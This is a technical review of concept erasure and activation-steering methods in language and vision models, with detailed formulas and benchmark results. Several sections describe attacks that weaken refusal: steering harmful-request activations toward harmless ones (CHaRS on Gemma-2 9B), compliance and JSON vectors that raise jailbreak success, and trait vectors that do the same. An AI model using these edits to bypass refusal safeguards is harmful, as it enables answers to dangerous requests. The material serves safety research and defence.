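In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much nonlinear predictors recover after LEACE. They applied it to the embeddings (vectors) that four vision models compute for photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. Language models may store concepts more linearly than these image models, but a linear probe's failure is evidently weak evidence of what a stronger classifier can find.

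Shrinking a concept without deleting it gives even less protection. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses soft filters, which scale some coordinates down but never to zero. Such a filter is invertible, so a newly fitted linear predictor can compensate with larger weights. The same holds for LEACE or ablation at any strength below 1.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test of a nonlinear eraser on short biographies. After erasure, three further kinds of nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 54.3 to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession stayed between 73 and 75%. On a second dataset, the classifiers beat the constant guess by up to about 7 percentage points. Such results hold only for the classifiers the researchers tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture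 that no edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### When the task is correlated with the concept

LEACE receives no information about what the activations are used for, so erasing a concept that is correlated with a useful task also removes part of the task signal. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The loss was much larger in a study by He and colleagues, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the rest. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small neural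 network fell by only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this loss with SPLINCE, which adds a second constraint. The covariance with the concept label Z must be zero, and the covariance with a task label Y must stay exactly as it was:

Cov(Px, Z) = 0 and Cov(Px, Y) = Cov(x, Y).

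A projection is defined by the directions it deletes and the directions it leaves unchanged. SPLINCE deletes the same directions as LEACE but makes sure to leave the task direction unchanged. This is impossible if the task and concept directions are parallel.

The benefit disappears if someone retrains an unregularised linear classifier on the edited activations. SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same information, so each edited version is an invertible linear function of the other, and a retrained classifier makes the same predictions from either. He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 on the X-rays. Inside a language model, however, the later layers keep their old weights, so the choice of what to preserve can matter.

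A developer can also transform the representation before erasing a concept from it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure the interference between two concepts as the share of one concept's predictability that is lost when LEACE erases the other. They train a transformation to reduce this interference. Applying it before existing erasure methods raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage.

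### Leakage within task groups

SPLINCE does not escape a further problem, which He and colleagues proved affects every eraser of this kind. Split the data by a two-valued task label. The covariance with the concept then has two parts:

Cov(x, Z) = average covariance within the groups + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Here q is the share of examples in group 1, μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' mean activations, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of each group that have the concept. Erasure sets the left side to zero. If the task groups still differ in their means and the concept is more common in one of them, the last term is not zero, so the covariance within the groups has to cancel it. An eraser must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave the concept linearly readable within at least one group. SPLINCE preserves the task signal by design, so it always does the latter.

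The same arithmetic applies to requests. If questions about chemistry are harmful more often than questions about cooking, erasing harmfulness across both must either make the two subjects harder to tell apart or leave harmful chemistry questions distinguishable from harmless ones.

On the X-rays, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, though the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.771. An ordinary audit would have missed this, because an attacker with only the embeddings scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings would seem to add nothing.

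TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, erases the concept's covariance within each task group but leaves the association between the groups. Compared with LEACE, it raised the linear detector's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.865, while leakage within the groups stayed about the same, at 0.767. This advantage depends on a strong association between task and concept. Across the 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

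These guarantees are exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, and a linear attacker did slightly better against it in that group than against LEACE. The squared error in the class means grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A language model's activations have several thousand dimensions. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate the covariance of these activations, whereas Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions with 256 prompts.

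## Concept switching and the matching of distributions

Erasure gives harmful and harmless states the same mean but doesn't specify where that mean should be. LEACE leaves it at the overall mean, which lies between the two groups. *Representation Surgery* argues that erasure is poorly suited to reducing toxicity, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from other text might write toxic text more often. A developer usually wants toxic states to become non-toxic ones, so the edit has to specify where the toxic states should move.

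The methods below steer activations toward a target group using that group's statistics, and they need no matched pairs of prompts. They differ in how closely they reproduce the target group and in whether they edit every state or only the harmful ones.

A toy example shows the differences. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, horizontal and vertical. The horizontal coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in benign states, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in harmful states. The vertical coordinate stands for everything else the activation encodes. It has mean 0 and the same distribution in both groups, and it is uncorrelated with the horizontal coordinate. The groups are equally large. Deleting the horizontal direction moves the harmful state (6, 1) to (0, 1). LEACE replaces the horizontal coordinate with its overall mean, 3, which moves the state to (3, 1), two benign standard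 deviations above the benign mean.

### Matching means and covariances

*Representation Surgery* considers edits that change only the states of a source class, such as toxic text, and leave the others alone. It proves that, among affine edits that give the two classes the same mean, the one that changes activations least adds the same vector to every source state:

x′ = x + μ_b − μ_h,

where μ_h is the mean of the harmful states and μ_b that of the benign ones. The average displacement has to equal the difference in means, and for a fixed average, the mean squared length of the displacements is smallest when they are all equal. This gives steering with a difference in means, until then a heuristic, a theoretical justification. In the example the edit subtracts 4 from the horizontal number, so (6, 1) goes to (2, 1).

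Translation leaves the spread of the harmful states unchanged. They now centre on the benign mean but scatter twice as widely around it as benign states do, so a nonlinear classifier could still pick many of them out. The paper's other method, MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), matches the covariance as well:

x′ = μ_b + A(x − μ_h), with A = Σ_h^(−1/2) (Σ_h^(1/2) Σ_b Σ_h^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_h^(−1/2).

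Σ_h and Σ_b are the covariance matrices of the harmful and benign groups. When the axes are uncorrelated, A multiplies each number's distance from the mean by the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example, that ratio is 1/2 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the horizontal number becomes 1 + (6 − 5)/2 = 1.5. The state moves from (6, 1), half a standard deviation above the harmful mean, to (1.5, 1), half a standard deviation above the benign mean.

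If both groups are Gaussian, MiMiC is also the optimal transport map between them, meaning it turns one distribution into the other with the smallest average squared movement. For other distributions, it matches only the means and covariances. The derivation assumes both covariance matrices have full rank, which requires more examples than dimensions.

Matching the covariance clearly helped in a fairness test. The researchers trained classifiers to predict people's professions from embeddings of short biographies, then measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women. With embeddings from Llama-2 7B, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after mean translation and 0.133 after LEACE. MiMiC reduced it to 0.085, and accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%.

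The evidence on toxicity, which comes from the 2019 model GPT-2 large, is harder to interpret. Toxicity was measured by scoring the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaging these scores over 10,000 prompts. The average fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with mean translation and to 0.29 with MiMiC. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. MiMiC therefore removed more toxicity but produced less natural text. Without a comparison at equal toxicity, we can't tell whether it is a better edit than mean translation or just a stronger one. DExperts, an older method that combines the outputs of several models, reached a toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.2.

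### Transport for each unit separately

A full covariance matrix for an activation of 4,096 numbers has more than eight million distinct entries to estimate. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid this by treating each number, or unit, on its own. Their method, Linear-AcT, records a unit's values on toxic sentences and on an equal number of non-toxic ones, sorts both lists, and pairs the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. In one dimension this pairing is the optimal transport plan. Linear-AcT then fits a straight line through the pairs:

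T(a) = ωa + β, with ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ² and β = m_b − ωm_a.

Here m_a and m_b are the two means, and ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the sorted values after subtracting them. The paper has b̃ᵢ² in the denominator, but the least-squares problem it states gives ãᵢ². If the two lists have distributions of the same shape, ω is the ratio of their standard deviations. Linear-AcT therefore does the same as MiMiC in the toy example, where the groups are Gaussian. The two methods differ when units are correlated, because Linear-AcT maps each unit separately and cannot control how the units vary together.

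When the aim is to suppress a concept, the method edits a value only if that value lies within the range seen on the source sentences, since the fitted line is unreliable outside it. A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old value with the new one, and λ = 1 is full transport. The researchers fitted the maps layer by layer, as Belrose and colleagues did for concept scrubbing.

Setting ω to 1 turns the method into Mean-AcT, a plain mean translation, so comparing the two shows what the scaling adds. Rodríguez and colleagues gave two models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU.

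| Model and edit | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, no edit | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, no edit | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

The scaling made no measurable difference to toxicity, and on Gemma it reduced fluency slightly more. It was more useful for adding a concept than for removing one. When the researchers steered Gemma-2 2B toward writing about a chosen subject, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about λ = 1, as the theory predicts, whereas Mean-AcT needed about 2.5. Scaling may therefore save developers from searching for the right strength.

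### Switching one concept for another

Gaintseva and colleagues look for a single affine map that can be applied to every state. Let Z₁ mark the examples of the source concept and Z₂ those of the target. Their method, MidSteer, solves

minimise E‖f(X) − X‖² subject to Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂).

After the edit, the source label has to covary with the activations exactly as the target label did before it. With one source and one target, and with c₁ = Cov(X, Z₁) and c₂ = Cov(X, Z₂), the solution simplifies to

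f(x) = x + (c₂ − c₁) · [c₁ᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁺c₁].

The fraction measures how strongly x expresses the source concept compared with an average state, after adjusting for correlations between features. The edit subtracts that much of c₁ and adds the same amount of c₂.

If Z₂ is constant, because no example contains the target, its covariance with the activations is zero. Then c₂ vanishes and the formula reduces to LEACE's. (It has c₁ where LEACE has the difference in means v, but c₁ is a multiple of v and the multiple cancels.)

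If every example belongs to exactly one of the two concepts, then Z₂ = 1 − Z₁ and c₂ = −c₁. The map now subtracts twice as much as LEACE does:

f(x) = x − 2c₁ · [c₁ᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁺c₁].

Gaintseva and colleagues call this case LEACE-Switch. LEACE moves a state to the neutral point, and LEACE-Switch moves it the same distance again in the same direction. The swap is symmetric, so it also turns benign states into harmful ones. In the toy example, the neutral point is at 3 on the horizontal axis, so (6, 1) goes to (0, 1). Deletion sends it to the same place, but only by coincidence.

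The reflection is centered on the overall mean, which is the midpoint between the two group means only when the groups are equally large. If 1% of the examples were harmful, the overall mean would be 1.04, and the reflection would move the average harmful state from 5 to −2.92, well past the benign mean of 1.

MidSteer can switch a source concept to a target concept without also switching the target to the source when both are small parts of a broader dataset. Suppose the whole dataset has mean zero and identity covariance, and the source and target concepts are equally common, with means (2, 0) and (0, 2). The formula then gives f(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₁ + x₂), which moves the source mean to (0, 2) and leaves the target mean unchanged, because an average target state does not express the source concept.

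Gaintseva and colleagues compared LEACE-Switch and MidSteer by using each to switch horses to motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. They measured how well each image matched the word "motorcycle" using scores from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. On prompts about horses, both methods raised the score from 49 to about 69. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch lowered the score from 70.7 to 53.3 and made SDXL draw horses instead, while MidSteer left the score at 70.7.

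### The same maps on a harmless state

The benign state (1.5, 1) shows the effect of applying an edit made for harmful states to a benign one. It starts half a standard deviation above the benign mean.

| Map | Harmful (6, 1) goes to | Benign (1.5, 1) goes to | New position of the benign state, in benign standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 below the benign mean |
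| LEACE | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 above |
| Mean translation | (2, 1) | (−2.5, 1) | 3.5 below |
| Covariance matching | (1.5, 1) | (−0.75, 1) | 1.75 below |
| Reflection | (0, 1) | (4.5, 1) | 3.5 above |

Mean translation and covariance matching move the harmful state in among the benign ones, but they push the benign state past the other benign states, away from the harmful ones. Reflection turns the benign state into an ordinary harmful one, a quarter of a standard deviation below the harmful mean. Deletion is not designed to reach a chosen point, but of these edits it leaves the benign state closest to the benign mean, because that mean happens to lie near zero. Harmless states also lay near zero along the refusal direction in Gemma 7B.

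A good destination therefore helps only if the edit also leaves harmless states alone. *Representation Surgery* includes this requirement in the definition, but in practice someone has to decide which states are harmful. For GPT-2, the researchers edited a state only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. In the toy example, that puts the boundary at 3. If both groups are Gaussian, the rule misses 16% of the harmful states and wrongly edits about 2% of the benign ones. The range limit in Linear-AcT would not protect the benign state at 1.5, since about 4% of harmful states lie below it.

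Developers also have to run a test like this as extra code, because they cannot build it into the weights as they can a single affine map.

### From toxicity to helpfulness

Gaintseva and colleagues tested MidSteer on a safety problem by switching toxicity to helpfulness in the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-chat. They edited the output of every attention layer and prompted the model with openings from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier scored toxicity, a reward model scored helpfulness, and another language model rated, from 0 to 10, how well the edited model still wrote about sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics. Vanilla steering here means directional ablation multiplied by the strength.

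| Edit and strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .371 | .117 | 8.46 |
| Vanilla steering, 3 | .369 | .102 | 8.45 |
| Vanilla steering, 5 | .380 | .029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | .344 | .117 | 8.47 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | .346 | .116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer, 1 | .388 | .118 | 8.5 |
| MidSteer, 3 | .309 | .117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer, 5 | .281 | .117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer at strength 5 cut toxicity by about a quarter without lowering the other two scores. Vanilla steering hardly reduced toxicity at any strength, and at 5 it ruined the model's writing on unrelated subjects. Accounting for correlations between features and aiming at a target both seem to have helped for this model. LEACE-Switch, which adjusts for correlations in the same way as MidSteer, preserved the unrelated concepts just as well.

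However, helpfulness never rose, even though it was the concept meant to replace toxicity. The experiment shows that MidSteer can suppress toxicity with little downside, but not that it replaces toxicity with something else.

The successful strengths are also far from MidSteer's default of 1, where the covariance condition holds exactly and the theorem proves the map optimal. At that default, toxicity rose slightly, to .388. At a strength of β, the covariance with the source label becomes (1 − β)c₁ + βc₂. In the toy example, where MidSteer is a reflection, a strength of 5 would move the average harmful state from 5 to −15, far beyond the benign mean of 1. The model may need the extra strength because the edit covers only the attention outputs, as in the attempt to erase horses. Toxicity also did not fall steadily as strength increased. It rose to .330 at 4 before dropping to .281, which suggests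 that the results are quite noisy.

The advantage did not carry over to Qwen2.5-14B, a newer and larger model. At best, MidSteer lowered its toxicity from .265 to .245 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to .244, both without changing helpfulness. Vanilla steering reached .246 with a small loss of helpfulness. The researchers also ran MMLU questions through both models, but they compared the wording of the edited and original answers instead of checking whether they were correct, so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy fell.

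### One shift or many

All these maps treat the source concept as a single cloud of states. Toxic text includes threats, insults and slurs, which may occupy different regions of activation space and need different shifts. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore divide the source and target states into clusters and move each region separately. Their method, CHaRS, works in three steps:

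1. It groups each set of activations into clusters with k-means, which assigns every activation to the nearest of k centres. The source centres are aᵢ and the target centres bⱼ.
2. It solves a transport problem between the clusters. The solution Pᵢⱼ is the share of the data that goes from source cluster i to target cluster j. An added entropy term spreads each source cluster over several targets.
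3. It moves a state x by a weighted average of the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ, giving more weight to source clusters near x:

x′ = x + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aᵢ), with wᵢⱼ(x) proportional to Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With one cluster on each side, the formula reduces to adding the difference in means.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS mainly as an attack, moving the states of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones so that the model would comply. On Gemma-2 9B, replacing the single difference in means with CHaRS raised the number of successful attacks from 95 to 102 of 104 requests (91.4% to 98.1%). The average score on five small benchmarks was 51.4 with the single vector and 52.3 with CHaRS, both far below the unedited model's 71.1. When the researchers ablated either kind of direction instead of adding it, the average stayed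 near 70. Benchmark scores therefore depended much more on whether directions were added or ablated than on the number of clusters.

On toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT but not with a plain difference in means. In October 2026, Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, supplied that comparison, using Gemma-2 2B and Granite-3.1 2B, a small model from IBM. He first proved an identity. Let pᵢ be the share of the source data in cluster i, and let Dᵢ be the average shift that the transport plan gives that cluster. Then, for any plan,

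Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = mean of the target states − mean of the source states.

Every target cluster receives its share of the data, so the average end point is always the target mean. The plan only determines how the same total shift is divided among the clusters. A clustered map can therefore differ from a single vector only for states whose weights differ from the cluster sizes.

With the settings in the released CHaRS code, the weights hardly vary between tokens. The code uses four clusters, and each point in them is an average over a whole text. The cluster centres lie close together compared with their distance from any single token, so every token receives nearly the same mixture. The average shift differed from the difference in means by less than 3%, and at strength 2 the CHaRS and difference-in-means edits produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts. Makarov also compared the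 original procedure, which edits every layer, with Mean-AcT. The two were equivalent in all eight tests, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

He then built a selective map that could behave differently. It has 32 clusters of individual tokens, strongly favours the nearest clusters, and sends each source cluster to only a few targets. As a control, he used a map with the same clusters and plan, but with weights that barely depend on the token, so it adds nearly the same vector everywhere.

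Stronger steering generally removes more toxicity but makes text less fluent, so comparing two maps at the same nominal strength can mislead. Makarov therefore also ran the difference in means at strengths up to 6 and compared its perplexity with the other map's at the point where it left the same amount of toxicity. The table shows how each clustered map at strength 3 differs from the plain difference in means.

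| Clustered map | Toxicity at equal strength, Gemma | Toxicity at equal strength, Granite | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released CHaRS settings | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Selective map | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant control | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The selective map beat the single vector, but the control achieved much of the same reduction in toxicity, though it barely depended on the token. When Makarov compared the selective map with the control directly, the map left significantly less toxicity on Granite but not on Gemma, and at matched toxicity it was significantly more fluent on Gemma but not on Granite. Part of the map's advantage over the single vector may therefore come from a better overall direction, which a single vector could supply.

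The improvement also depends on strong steering. At strength 1, which moves each state by one full difference in means, the selective map had no significant advantage. At strength 3, every map raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 23 to 37%, which is considerable damage to harmless text. Here too the selective map looked somewhat better, since at strength 2 it raised perplexity on these prompts less than a difference-in-means edit strong enough to remove the same amount of toxicity.

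The choice of transport plan mattered more than one might expect from the identity. With the entropy setting from the CHaRS code, the plan sent every toxic cluster toward nearly the same point, the mean of the non-toxic states. Combined with 32 clusters and narrow weights, this reduced the text at strength 3 to repeated fragments. Makarov suggests that the shifts then cancelled whatever distinguished one cluster from another, though he did not test this explanation. If he is right, an average of benign states can be a poor target because it lacks the information in any particular benign state.

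In its released form, clustered transport is not worth its added complexity for reducing toxicity. It behaves like a single vector, yet it has to store the clusters and compute distances to them for every token, and it cannot be built into the weights. The selective map is easier to justify when strong steering is unavoidable, but the evidence comes from two small models and continuations of at most 50 tokens. Makarov chose its settings partly on the prompts he later used to evaluate it, and on Gemma its advantage was not significant under one of two further toxicity classifiers. He did not test the simplest alternative, a single vector equal to the selective map's average push. If that vector did equally well, the clusters would have been useful only for finding it.

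## Steering vectors on harmful requests

Mean translation is one use of activation addition, the run-time edit h′ = h + αv. Researchers have used activation addition to strengthen refusal, and developers use it to control things unrelated to safety, such as the format of replies. Its effect on harmful requests depends on what the vector represents and which inputs the edit is applied to.

### One vector, two descriptions

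Suppose v is the benign mean minus the harmful mean, μ_b − μ_h. At α = 1, rearranging the terms gives

h′ − μ_b = h − μ_h.

At α = 1, the new state has the same position relative to the benign mean as the old one had relative to the harmful mean. Moving away from the harmful mean and moving toward the benign one are the same calculation here. The average harmful state reaches the benign mean only at this value of α. At α = 0.5 it stops halfway, and at α = 2 it overshoots by the original distance between the two means.

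These methods differ in the contrast that defines the steering vector v and in whether the operator steers every input or only suspicious ones. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones gives a different vector from comparing refused requests with answered ones, and neither resembles a vector for a reply format. The methods can't be distinguished by whether they steer away from harmful states or toward safe ones.

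### Harmfulness and refusal

Comparing harmful with harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because a chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's states for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. States therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second, as the two directions of Chua and colleagues would suggest.

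Each position yields a direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.1 suggests a slight overlap.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) describes how such a figure can mislead. Kwon also found a cosine near 0.1 and concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but later withdrew the claim. The test prompts included harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the model refused many of them. The refusal direction therefore partly tracked alarming words. When Kwon varied harm and wording separately, the model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words.

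Zhao, Huang and colleagues have better evidence from a causal test. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task where the two would have different effects. After each request, they appended a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", but subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly". It seems instead to make the model more likely to use words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

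Later results mostly agree that the harm and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction of a multilingual model with the change in its activations when it refuses, and found a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. However, one of its causal tests did not reproduce in GPT-OSS against a random-direction control, so the evidence for that causal claim comes only from a Qwen model.

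Refusal can still depend on harmfulness even when the two have separate directions. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced how detected content leads to refusal in three small models, and found that an attention head in the middle layers helps start the process and later heads strengthen it. A jailbreak can interrupt this process without hiding the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model's internal state at the end of the instruction still looked harmful. A detector they built from that state caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier.

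### A benign-looking state can be unsafe

Moving a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests can remove the signal that triggers refusal. The subject and details of the request remain in the rest of the activation and in the vectors of earlier tokens, which later layers can still use, so the model may then answer it like an ordinary question. Abdullaev and colleagues relied on this in their attack on Gemma-2 9B. The safe counterpart of a dangerous question is a refusal, although a benign state is a sensible target for toxic text.

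Developers can cause the same failure by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors a company might add to make a model more useful. They built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The JSON vector, meant to make the model reply in a common data format, is the mean difference in activations between 400 queries with an instruction to use JSON and the same queries without it. Both worked as intended. Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2 7B's share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%.

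Both vectors also weakened the models' safety. On 400 direct requests from HarmBench, compliance steering raised the attack success rate of Llama-3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. (An appendix gives 4% and 36% for the same comparison.) JSON steering raised Llama-2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. The researchers also used CoP, an automated attack that rewrites each request until the model complies. It succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but they were tested on only 50 requests, and JSON steering added two successes for one attack and three for the other.

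The size of the effect depends on the measure, and the evidence for the JSON vector is weaker. Xiong and colleagues also used two classifiers to count refusals on SorryBench, a second set of harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of questions refused.

| Model and classifier | No steering | Compliance | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, RoBERTa | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-2 7B, Mistral | 90 | 83 | 86 |
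| Llama-3 8B, RoBERTa | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama-3 8B, Mistral | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma 7B, RoBERTa | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma 7B, Mistral | 90 | 68 | 85 |

The classifiers give very different refusal rates for the unsteered Llama-3 8B, so at least one of them misses many refusals or labels many other responses as refusals. All of them show a lower refusal rate after every edit, though the Mistral classifier shows a drop of only 3 to 5 points for the JSON vector.

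The form of the JSON edit is relevant to the question of destinations. Xiong and colleagues did not add a fixed amount of the unit vector u, but set

h′ = h + (z̄ − h·u)u,

where z̄ is the average component along u of prompts that ask for JSON. This is the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues, with JSON prompts supplying the reference value. A natural destination for the format did not protect refusal, perhaps because the JSON direction overlaps with others that affect whether a model refuses.

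To study the mechanism, Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a reply, where a model begins either a refusal or an answer. They also plotted late-layer states in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps similar points together but distorts distances. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a line drawn between the harmful and harmless groups, as did 58.2% after JSON steering.

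The researchers call this plot illustrative, and its percentages do not track behaviour well. In Llama-3 8B, the model plotted, JSON steering lowered refusals by only 2 or 3 points, while compliance steering lowered them by 14 or 56. The shift along a linear harm classifier in the original space would be more informative. If the classifier scores a state h as w·h, steering with vector v at strength α changes every score by α(w·v), so the single dot product w·v gives the distance, per unit of strength, that every request moves toward the harmless side.

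### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

Vectors unrelated to compliance or format can cause the same problem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions, as the mean difference between activations on the answer that expresses the trait and activations on the opposite answer. They then added the vectors to six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and posed harmful requests with and without two simple jailbreaks.

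Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. A trait's meaning poorly predicted its effect. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. Steering with a self-awareness vector had the opposite effect on both attack success and refusals of harmless requests.

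Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success rate of one jailbreak. Vectors pointing against refusal raised the success rate. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship. Each regression uses only about nine vectors, judging by the reported correlations and p-values, so these percentages are imprecise.

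Li and colleagues then removed the part of each trait vector that lies along the refusal direction before adding it. This shrank the average effect on attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model, so that part does not explain the whole effect. They suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction and that later layers may rebuild the removed part. It is also possible that trait vectors with a large overlap share other features that cause most of the effect. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction can still help a developer spot risky vectors, but removing the component along that direction is not enough to make them safe.

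### Adding harm instead

Kwon tested whether moving requests toward harmful states would restore refusal, the reverse of suppressing it by moving them toward harmless states. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B under a jailbreak that had cut its refusals of harmful requests to almost nothing. None of the layers and strengths tested restored refusal only for harmful requests. The best setting brought refusals of harmful requests back to 83%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. Larger strengths garbled the model's output.

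Keeping the direction, layer and strength fixed, Kwon compared adding the vector at every token with adding it only at the reply's tokens. Adding it at every token restored 58% of refusals on harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only at the reply's tokens restored 48% and made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Evidently, adding the harm direction to the user's prompt makes later layers represent a harmless request as harmful. Random vectors of the same length restored 14% of refusals on average, so part of the benefit came from disrupting the jailbreak rather than from conveying harm.

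Kwon got better results than with the harm vector by using the difference between the model's average states when it refused harmful requests and when a jailbreak made it comply with the same requests, both taken early in its replies. Adding this vector early in the replies to new harmful requests restored refusal to 74%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A random vector of equal length restored no refusals. With Phi-3-mini, the same method restored refusal of harmful requests to 69%. The harm vector and this one may differ in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of contrast. Still, it favours steering a jailbroken request toward the model's state when it refuses that kind of request over steering it toward the state for harmful requests in general.

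### Letting the input set the strength

Several defences add a refusal vector but vary its strength, aiming for a strong push on jailbreaks and almost none on harmless requests. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use two coefficients:

h′ = h + λ_r v_RD + λ_c v_HD.

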